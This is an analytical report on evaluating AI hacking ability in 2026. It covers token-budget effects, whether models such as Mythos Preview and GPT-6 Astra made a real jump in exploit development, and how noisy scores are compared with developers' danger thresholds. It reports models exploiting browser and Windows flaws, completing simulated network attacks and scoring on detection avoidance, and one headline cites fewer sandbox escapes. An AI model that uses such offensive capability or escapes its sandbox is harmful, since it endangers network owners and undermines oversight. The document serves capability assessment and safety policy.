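Suppose one attempt with 50 million tokens succeeds 60% of the time. Ten independent attempts with 5 million tokens each use the same total, and if each succeeds 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 89%. But if the task can't be done in 5 million tokens, all ten will fail. A long attempt lets an agent build on its work and repair mistakes, while separate attempts let it start over after a bad start.

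The AISI paper compared the two approaches on five benchmarks, with the same total number of tokens for each.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long attempt | At least one success in ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67% | 70% |
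| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 63% | 65% |

On the last three, one long attempt did better than ten short ones unless the total budget was close to the maximum. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts, but the test had only 12 problems. The results in the right-hand column also depend on somebody being able to recognise the correct answer among ten. Hackers usually can, but the comparison didn't include any hacking tests.

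### What larger budgets revealed

To measure the effect of the budget, researchers can give every attempt a high token limit and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The score at a smaller budget b is the share of attempts that succeeded within b tokens. Plotting this share against b gives a capability curve.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported such curves from a joint study with Irregular. When an agent's record of its work grew too long, software summarized the older parts so that the agent could continue. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate on AISI's hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

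AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5 percentage points. At that rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. Attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. AISI's later paper has 71 challenges, so five attempts at each would cost about $3,600 at that price.

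AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) combined these results with tests in software, mathematics and medicine. All ten models' hacking scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, so their scores at that limit are lower bounds on what they could do. However, the 8% figure represents few tasks, about six if the suite had 71.

A high score at a large budget might mean only that developers are spending more on each task. But a model may also use more tokens because it can now do longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates these two explanations and argues that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending. The AISI paper supports that view. On all six benchmarks in its task-by-task analysis, newer models could solve more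 tasks, and on four of them they used fewer tokens on tasks they could solve.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared token use with the time a skilled human would need. For 78 of its hacking challenges and 211 of METR's software tasks, it took the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. The relationship was roughly

tokens = c × (human time)^γ

where c is a constant and γ is between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person 60 times as long therefore needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. A fixed limit cuts off long tasks first, so a test can make a model look unable to handle long tasks when it has simply run out of tokens. No model completed AISI's 32-step network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

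The exact relationship is uncertain. AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. The rise from a minute to an hour is about a thousandfold, far more than the formula gives. The data also leave out tasks that no agent solved within its limit, which probably makes the slope too shallow. In mathematics, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) likewise found that the number of tokens needed for a correct answer grew more slowly than human solving time.

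Results on individual tasks can be far from the trend. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, with only 2.5 million tokens, succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks estimated to take more than eight hours.

### The time horizon at two budgets

AISI summarises a model's hacking ability as an 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model has an 80% chance of success. To estimate it, researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

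P(success) = σ(a − b × ln t)

Here t is the human time, σ is the logistic function, a sets the general level of success, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives

80% horizon = exp((a − ln 4) / b)

With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The horizon measures how long tasks take a human, not how long the model can work.

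In July, AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the frontier horizon from about 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. According to the formula for token use, if tokens were the only obstacle, models with 20 times the budget should complete tasks at least 20 times as long. The frontier horizon rose only about sevenfold, which suggests that models also fail long tasks for other reasons.

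The 14-hour estimate is much less certain than the finding that the budget matters. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so 14 is an extrapolation, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In May it said that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were so high that horizons became impossible to calculate. If a model succeeds at tasks of nearly every length, b is close to zero and the formula no longer gives a usable horizon. The July analysis used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values of a and b. Such a fit can produce a finite horizon, but that horizon depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

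Such choices can change METR's software horizons. In January, METR (2026) estimated that different conventions for timing humans could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its own penalty had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. Errors of that size wouldn't explain a sevenfold difference, but extrapolating past the longest task could introduce larger errors.

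A low-budget score calculated from a long attempt may also be wrong. In a July guide to measures of ability, METR (2026) explains that cutting off a long attempt is equivalent to running a low-budget one only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that knows it has 2.5 million tokens might take a quicker route than it would in the first 2.5 million of a 50-million-token attempt. Cutting off the long attempt would then understate the low-budget score and exaggerate the benefit of extra tokens.

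### How a budget can create a jump or hide an acceleration

For models released in the year before the July study, AISI found that the fitted trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4 months at the lower budget, they would double every 2.5 months at the higher one.

The table uses those doubling times to work backwards from the 2-hour and 14-hour estimates. The figures for a year earlier are invented for illustration.

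| Token limit | Horizon a year earlier | Horizon now | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million both times | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 8-fold |
| 50 million both times | 30 minutes | 14 hours | 28-fold |
| 2.5 million, then 50 million | 15 minutes | 14 hours | 56-fold |

A tester who raised the limit between the two assessments would report twice the gain that occurred at the higher budget. Keeping the low limit would correctly measure progress for users who spend little, but would miss much faster progress for anyone able to spend 20 times as much. The right budget for a safety test depends on which attackers the tester is worried about.

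The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for its long-run trend so that models can be compared, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Its other results need more careful comparison because the token limits vary or are not given. In its April evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI used up to 2.5 million tokens on easier challenges and up to 50 million on harder ones. Its chart for the harder challenges starts with models from August 2025, and AISI gives no token limit for its statement that no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. Some of the rise from zero to Mythos Preview's 73% could therefore come from a larger budget.

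Testers can avoid a false jump by running old and new models at the same computing budgets. If the old model is no longer available, they can at least use the new model's curve of score against budget to find its score at the old model's budget limit.

Researchers disagree about whether newer models gain more from each extra token. AISI says they turn additional computing into larger gains. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, but finds that the largest useful budget grows over time. Both could be true if newer models improve at about the same rate as older ones but keep improving for longer as the budget grows. A test with a low token limit would then miss the difference, because it would stop before the older models levelled off.

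### Where extra tokens make little difference

On HealthBench, raising the limit from about 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. Scores did rise with ten separate attempts, so extra computing can help on this test even though longer attempts barely do. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code or testing an attack.

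How much a larger budget improves software results depends on the starting budget. In AISI's July study, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. But some published TerminalBench tests already allow the equivalent of 7.3 million tokens, and raising the budget from there to 10 million added 1.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points.

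METR found a similar limit in its software tests. In February 2026, it raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon barely changed (METR, 2026). The result was preliminary and covers only one model from November 2025, but it is a good reason not to apply AISI's steeper hacking trend to software in general.

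AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A higher average can therefore hide declines on particular tasks, whatever the computing budget. In July, AISI described the work behind this finding and the token formula as forthcoming.

### Publishing the whole curve

According to METR's July guide, a single score is enough if performance levels off at a fairly low budget. If the curve is still rising, METR recommends a measure that accounts for the extra spending. The AI researcher Noam Brown made a related proposal in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. He called for tests to report how performance changes with the amount of computing used, and for developers' safety policies to account for realistic high-budget use.

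Some evaluators and developers already publish curves of performance against computing budget. AISI's April evaluation plotted the average number of steps that models completed in its network attack at every budget up to 100 million tokens. OpenAI published the probability that its model would solve Erdős's unit distance problem with different amounts of computing.

Even a curve that covers a wide range of token budgets may end too early. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model complete new tasks, and to forecast high-budget results from smaller-budget attempts. The most capable models have improved since AISI's July estimates. In December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2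 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack.

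## Was the 2026 advance in AI hacking ability a real jump?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners, mainly because the model was so good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it should prevent) only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically for this, and the researchers attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

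Outsiders using public test scores disagreed about how far the model was ahead of the trend in hacking ability. In May, the blogger pointestimate's *How good is Mythos?* estimated the lead at about three weeks. In June, Epoch AI estimated it at seven months.

### What 2 against 181 measures

The 181 successes came from 250 attempts. Anthropic had turned its earlier Firefox experiment into a fixed test, with five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. Each attempt scored 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control of the program or 1 for a complete exploit. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 on this test, so the comparison doesn't depend on the vague "several hundred". The percentages below come from Anthropic's charts, as transcribed in hugobowne's notes on the test, *Firefox 147*, and the averages are calculated from those percentages.

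| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploit | 0.8% | 72.4% |
| At least partial control | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Average score with half marks | 8.0% | 78.2% |
| Complete exploit, two bugs removed | about 0% | 4.4% |
| At least partial control, two bugs removed | 7.6% | 85.2% |

The 0.8% for Opus 4.6 is 2 successes in 250 attempts, so the complete-exploit rate rose 90-fold under matching conditions. Partial credit makes the ratio much smaller, because Opus 4.6 gained some control in 38 attempts. But the rise still doesn't look gradual, since the average score with partial credit goes from 8% to 78%.

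The last two rows matter more because almost every successful run used the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes it started from. The model could look through all the crashes and choose the most promising, so the 250 attempts were far from 250 separate problems. When Anthropic removed the two bugs and repeated the test, complete exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4% of attempts. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

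A count of successful attempts therefore exaggerates the breadth of the advance. Mythos Preview had become very reliable at exploiting two bugs and could occasionally exploit two more. Its lead in partial control is much broader, since that lead hardly changed when the two easiest targets were removed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better without the two bugs, gaining at least partial control in 12.0% of its attempts, up from 4.4%. After reading some of these attempts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 recognised the best targets but couldn't exploit them, and had more success once it had to look elsewhere. Two bugs can therefore change the size of the gap between models and whether a score rises or falls.

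The test also left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so a complete exploit there would not, by itself, let an attacker take over a Firefox user's computer.

### Complete attacks on a simulated network

The advance looks less dramatic on "The Last Ones", the AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack. The institute gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview ten runs each, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

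| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, first version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Best run | 28 steps | 32 steps |

The first row looks like the arrival of a new ability, while the other two look like steady improvement. pointestimate cites the best run, in which Opus 4.6 had already come within four steps of finishing.

Three successes against none is also weak statistical evidence. Fisher's exact test asks how often a difference this large would appear if both models had the same success rate. Given three successes somewhere among the 20 runs, the chance that all three belong to one model is

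p = 2 × C(10, 3) / C(20, 3) = 240 / 1,140 = 0.21

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The factor of 2 is there because either model could have had the three successes. A result that chance would produce one time in five can't establish a jump.

Multiplying success rates across steps could explain the results, according to a rough calculation. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and a run ends at its first failure. An average of 16 completed steps then implies a 4.7% chance of failure at each step, and an average of 22 implies 2.4%. The chance of completing the attack would rise from about 22% to 46%. At 22%, ten runs would all fall short about 9% of the time, which is unlikely but not remarkable. So the first results are compatible with the error rate per step having halved, without any sudden change. The steps surely aren't equally hard, though, and one difficult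 step could produce the same averages.

The evidence became stronger in May, when AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs. Opus 4.6 completed it in none of 10 (p = 0.01 for the difference). The newer version's result is not clearly different from that of the earlier version, which completed it 3 times, because chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

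The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. This range simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview had failed it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so testers learned little about its ability to attack the industrial systems in the later stages.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones", in 2 of 10 runs in AISI's first report on it and 3 of 10 in the May report. On AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. AISI had reported a slightly higher score for Mythos Preview, 73%, in April. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. The Decoder notes that the gap between the top two is within the margin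 of error. All four percentages would fit a set of 21 challenges with five attempts at each, and in that case the top two differed by 3 successful attempts out of 105.

These networks are easier targets than well-run real ones. The model starts with access to the network, faces no defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

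### Three weeks ahead or seven months?

To say that a model is ahead of trend, an analyst has to choose the tests, the earlier models and the shape of the trend line. AISI's trend uses its 80% time horizon for hacking tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model is left out.

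Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. AISI couldn't measure how far above because of a ceiling effect: the models succeeded at nearly all of its longest tasks. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

The two outside analyses give very different estimates.

| | pointestimate, May | Epoch AI, June |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, months ahead | 0.75 (90th percentile 2.6) | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) |
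| GPT-5.5, months ahead | 1.36 (90th percentile 4.8) | 3 (90% interval 1 to 5) |
| Tests | AISI's tests, CyberGym and a Microsoft test of cyber defence | About fifteen, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym |
| How it combines them | Median of separate trend lines | One scale of ability |

For each test, pointestimate took the best scores before Mythos Preview and fitted a line to them:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α + βt

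Here s is the score, t is the date in months, and α and β set the line's height and slope. The transformation on the left stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where raw scores move slowly. A new model's lead in months is its vertical distance from the line divided by β. Suppose the line predicted 80% for April and rose by 0.25 a month on the transformed scale. A score of 83.1% that April would be about 0.8 months ahead.

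Part of the disagreement comes from **different versions of the model**. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from the stronger one that partners received in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, and some published scores come from it. The May analysis used AISI's first results, which were 3 complete attacks and a failure on Cooling Tower, and it appeared before the later result of 6 complete attacks in 10 attempts.

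**Saturated tests** also help explain why the two estimates differ. CyberGym was pointestimate's strongest evidence against a large jump. It has 1,507 tasks, which keeps sampling error low, and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on the trend line and barely above GPT-5.5's 81.8%. Anthropic's original chart showed a bigger gain over Opus 4.6 because it used a score of 67% for that model, but Epoch AI uses a later figure of 74%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym scores were already close to the highest achievable, because some task descriptions are too vague and the instructions don't make clear that the model must use one particular flaw.

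On the transformed scale, the gap between the two models depends heavily on the highest achievable score, which is unknown. The gap is 0.09 units if 100% is achievable, but it would be 0.54, six times as large, if faulty tasks made 85% the highest possible score. Nobody has established that the maximum is 85%, but the example shows how two models could look tied on a large, precise test without being equally capable.

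**Newer, harder tests** explain most of the rest. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public exploit test was hard enough for it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared within the next few weeks. With a two-hour limit and the usual defences turned off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and Opus 4.6 in 15. The figures are 226 and 36 if success through a different flaw also counts. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took full control on 21 of 41 flaws, counting runs with automatic encouragement, while no other model did so with the same software.

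With that many tasks, luck can't explain the ExploitGym result. In CyberGym, a model only has to trigger a crash, while in ExploitGym it has to use the underlying flaw to take control of the program. The two analyses therefore partly measure different skills, and a model can be on trend at causing crashes but far ahead of trend at exploitation.

Combining the tests in different ways makes this difference larger. Within each simulation, pointestimate took the median lead across tests. A model that was on trend in five tests and ten months ahead in a sixth would have a median lead of zero. This protects the estimate from a single outlier, but it also removes a real jump in one skill. Epoch AI's scale, by contrast, lets a large gain on a few tests raise the total. Epoch AI says much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and a test on financial contracts.

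Epoch AI's approach also has a weakness. Older models score near zero on the new tests, so these tests provide little information about how fast exploitation improved before April. The index estimates that earlier rate from easier tests, which assumes that one ability underlies them all. If exploitation and simpler hacking skills improve at different rates, "seven months" describes neither well. The interval of 3 to 13 months is wide, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the assumption is wrong.

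**The choice of trend line** matters even when the tests are similar. On Anthropic's index of general ability, Mythos Preview was 5 to 7 months ahead of a line through the company's own earlier models. pointestimate used Epoch AI's general index, which includes other developers' models, and found a lead of about 1 month, with a range from 1 month behind to 3.7 months ahead. A developer that catches up after falling behind its rivals can appear to break its own trend. These figures are for general ability, but the same problem would arise with hacking.

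The result also depends on which date is used for each model. For other models, pointestimate used the public release date, but for Mythos Preview it had to use the announcement date. Using the announcement date increases a model's apparent lead by the time between its announcement and its release.

Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to exploit development because it uses the stronger version and tests on which models could still score higher. The May estimate is still good evidence that many other hacking skills were improving at roughly the expected rate. The two ranges nearly meet, with only the gap between 2.6 and 3 months separating them, so a lead of about three months would not be very surprising under either analysis.

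### Why more discovered flaws don't prove a jump

Anthropic claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, but the evidence about finding them is harder to interpret.

Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with an unchanged model.

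Carlini and colleagues found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, after about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. To find out whether Opus 4.6 had the same ability, testers would have to give it a similar number of runs on the same software. Comparing flaws found per dollar would be more informative than counting flaws.

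Some evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding security flaws. The security company AISLE reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding one in a large program, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. A better test was curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than the earlier tools had. But one program with few flaws left is limited evidence of how well a model would do elsewhere.

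Reports from Glasswing partners are more favourable. Mozilla compared the model to elite security researchers, though it found no new classes of flaw, and Cloudflare noted that it raised few false alarms. These organisations received free credits, so they aren't entirely neutral. Epoch AI thinks the main improvement was in sorting real, serious flaws from false or minor ones. Skill at writing exploits helps with this sorting, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

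Anthropic's tests on open-source software allow a cleaner comparison because every model gets the same targets. Opus 4.8 triggered a crash in 61.5% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 76.7%, and its successor, Mythos 5, in 80%. Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.8 is solid but far smaller than the change from 0.8% to 72.4% on Firefox.

### Did later models return to the old trend?

Anthropic's next models were only modestly better than Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 produced 221 complete exploits in 250 attempts on the same Firefox test in June, and Mythos 5.1 produced 245 in September. With scores this close to the maximum, the test can't show much further progress, so the latest small gains are weak evidence of how fast the models' hacking ability is improving.

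Claude Opus 5, a general model that Anthropic did not train specifically for hacking, did worse than either. It produced 131 complete exploits, fewer than Mythos Preview months earlier, but gained at least partial control in 87.2% of its attempts, close to Mythos 5's 90.0%. On the open-source test, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all found crashes in about 80% of attempts, but took full control of 4, 13 and 17 targets respectively. Both results fit Anthropic's description of Opus 5 as substantially behind Mythos 5 in exploiting flaws. Among these newer models, the ability to find flaws has levelled off on the open-source test, while the ability to exploit them continues to improve.

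In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model is better at finding vulnerabilities, which suggests that the levelling off may not have lasted.

OpenAI's models then made another large advance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on FrontierCyber, a test that uses current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The difference is 23 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 even if one treats the two models' results as separate samples, so chance doesn't explain it.

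Success rates did not fall steadily as graded difficulty rose. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top grade. Irregular had graded the challenges by predicted difficulty, and the grades evidently don't match how hard the challenges were for the models, so a forecaster couldn't treat the grades as evenly spaced.

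Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, CyScenarioBench, covers models from both companies. Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2%, Mythos 5 36.7%, Sol 27% and Astra 59%. The test has only ten scenarios, too few to show that Mythos 5 was better than Mythos Preview. On short, separate tasks, the differences between Sol and Astra were small, partly because Sol was already near the maximum on many of them. Their scores on avoiding detection were about the same (51% and 52%).

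The clearest all-or-nothing result came in December, on AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy. It has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and, unlike that network, no deliberately planted route for the attacker. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11 (a technical fault stopped its twelfth), and Sol in none. Even if Sol made only three attempts, a split this complete between it and GPT-6 Astra would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

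Sampling error therefore doesn't explain the result this time, but pass/fail scoring could, because a count of complete attacks doesn't show how close Sol came. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out two weaknesses in the test: nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary user could get them to do.

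AISI calls the results a rapid advance since April. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it counts the spring gains by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it has seen on long attacks. But Mythos 5 did not complete AISI's hardest range, so the spring models still had plenty of room to improve, even though they had maxed out several tests in use at the time.

None of these results suggests that hacking ability has returned to its trend from before April. It is still unclear whether it is now rising faster or made a one-time jump and then resumed its earlier pace. Anthropic favours a one-time jump for its own models' *general* ability, and the small hacking gains from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 also fit that pattern. Astra's results fit it less well, but the two trend analyses predate Astra, and the newer tests have too little history to establish a reliable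 trend. A few large releases at irregular intervals could also look like a series of breaks in the trend even if the long-run pace were constant.

### The part that survives finer measurement

The best evidence of a real jump comes from tests that score triggering a flaw separately from exploiting it. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models recent security updates and asked them to work out which flaw each update fixed, trigger it, and then build a complete exploit. Every model had three attempts per flaw at each of the last two stages. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8, the next best model.

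| Software | Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, 18 flaws | Triggered the flaw | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox, 18 flaws | Complete exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Windows, 21 flaws | Triggered the flaw | 15 | 18 |
| Windows, 21 flaws | Complete exploit | 0 | 8 |

The lead in triggering flaws is three in each case, which could easily be luck. The lead in complete exploits is much larger. On Windows, if the two models were equally capable, the same model would get all eight successes less than 1% of the time. The Firefox evidence is weaker by itself because there are only 18 flaws and both models had some successes.

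A small improvement in triggering flaws can't account for the gap in exploiting them. On Firefox, Mythos Preview exploited 8 of the 14 flaws it could trigger (57%), and Opus 4.8 exploited 2 of 11 (18%). On Windows, Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the flaws it could trigger, and Opus 4.8 exploited none. Most of the difference arises after the model has triggered the flaw, which is also where the scores on ExploitBench's ladder diverged.

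Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the results on five levels of severity. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, between two and four times as many as Opus 4.6. It reached the highest level, full control, on ten targets, while Opus 4.6 reached it on none.

The case for a jump in exploit development is therefore strong. It doesn't depend on a single pass/fail score, a handful of runs or one set of flaws, and the jump appears when testers measure the preceding stage separately. The first complete attacks on "The Last Ones" add little to that case, and the surge in reported vulnerabilities adds even less.

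But a complete exploit takes several steps, and the advance looks less abrupt when those steps are examined. In several attempts on Windows, Opus 4.8 built most of the necessary parts but couldn't combine them. Opus 4.6 had gained partial control in 15% of its attempts on the original Firefox test. A tester could have inferred from these near misses that models were getting closer, but not that the next one would succeed so often.

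The early version of Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability was close to GPT-5.5's, is another intermediate point, so hacking ability did not rise from Opus 4.6's level to the April version's in one step. Anthropic and the outside testers who had the early version could observe this stage, but a chart that includes only released models omits it.

A jump between releases doesn't imply a jump relative to model size. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos was on trend given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was itself a kind of break. To test this, researchers would need exploit scores from a series of models of known size, trained on similar data, with several between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The public scores show a large gain between releases in one dangerous skill, but they can't separate the effect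 of size from that of better training.

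## How should an uncertain score be compared with a danger threshold?

Whether a model's skill at writing exploits grew steadily or jumped, its developer has to decide if the model needs stronger safeguards. That decision is yes or no, but test scores rise by degrees and carry sampling error.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That wording allows for a safety margin but doesn't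 specify its size.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and centres on industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety work, and regular risk reports with external review. Anthropic also changed two thresholds in 2026, one for automating AI research and one for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes both changes. It lists the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale as one limitation of its argument about misaligned models.

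The threshold for AI research concerns AI help that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Neither statement is a comparison of a score with a cut-off. Readers also can't tell from the word "uncertain" whether Anthropic thought the chance that the model had met the threshold was 5% or 45%.

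The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. For some automated tests, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score that suggests a model may have reached one of these levels. One example is the 36.4% threshold on its test of faulty laboratory protocols. An internal advisory group weighs models' scores together with other evidence, and the company's leaders make the decision.

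Google DeepMind uses early warnings more formally. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", and its testers set an alert threshold below each one. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for a hacking level but not the level itself. It responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

These rules leave much to judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so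 its score may no longer apply.

### Three decisions between an answer and a verdict

A typical test involves three yes-or-no decisions, though people often talk about a single "threshold". A grader decides whether the model succeeded on each item. Testers choose a cut-off for the whole suite and check whether the model's average reaches it. The developer then declares whether the model has the dangerous capability, usually after looking at several suites and asking experts. The measurement explanation for sudden abilities is mostly about the first decision, and grading items more finely doesn't remove the other two.

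On a suite of 40 independent items with a cut-off of 50%, a model needs 20 passes to reach the cut-off. A model with a true success rate of 45% will do so about 32% of the time, and one with a true rate of 55% will fall short about 21% of the time.

If the testers switch to partial credit and the standard deviation of the result on an item falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a model with a true average of 45% would reach the cut-off by luck only about 10% of the time. But a model that improves from 49% to 51% would still cross the cut-off, and a model at exactly 50% would still have roughly even odds of landing on either side. The testers would also have to choose the cut-off again, because earning half the credit is not the same as solving half the items.

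How a developer combines results can matter as much as the cut-offs. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at the cut-off on two separate suites, so it has an independent 50% chance of reaching each one. The developer will declare a capability 25% of the time if it requires the model to reach both cut-offs, and 75% of the time if it requires only one.

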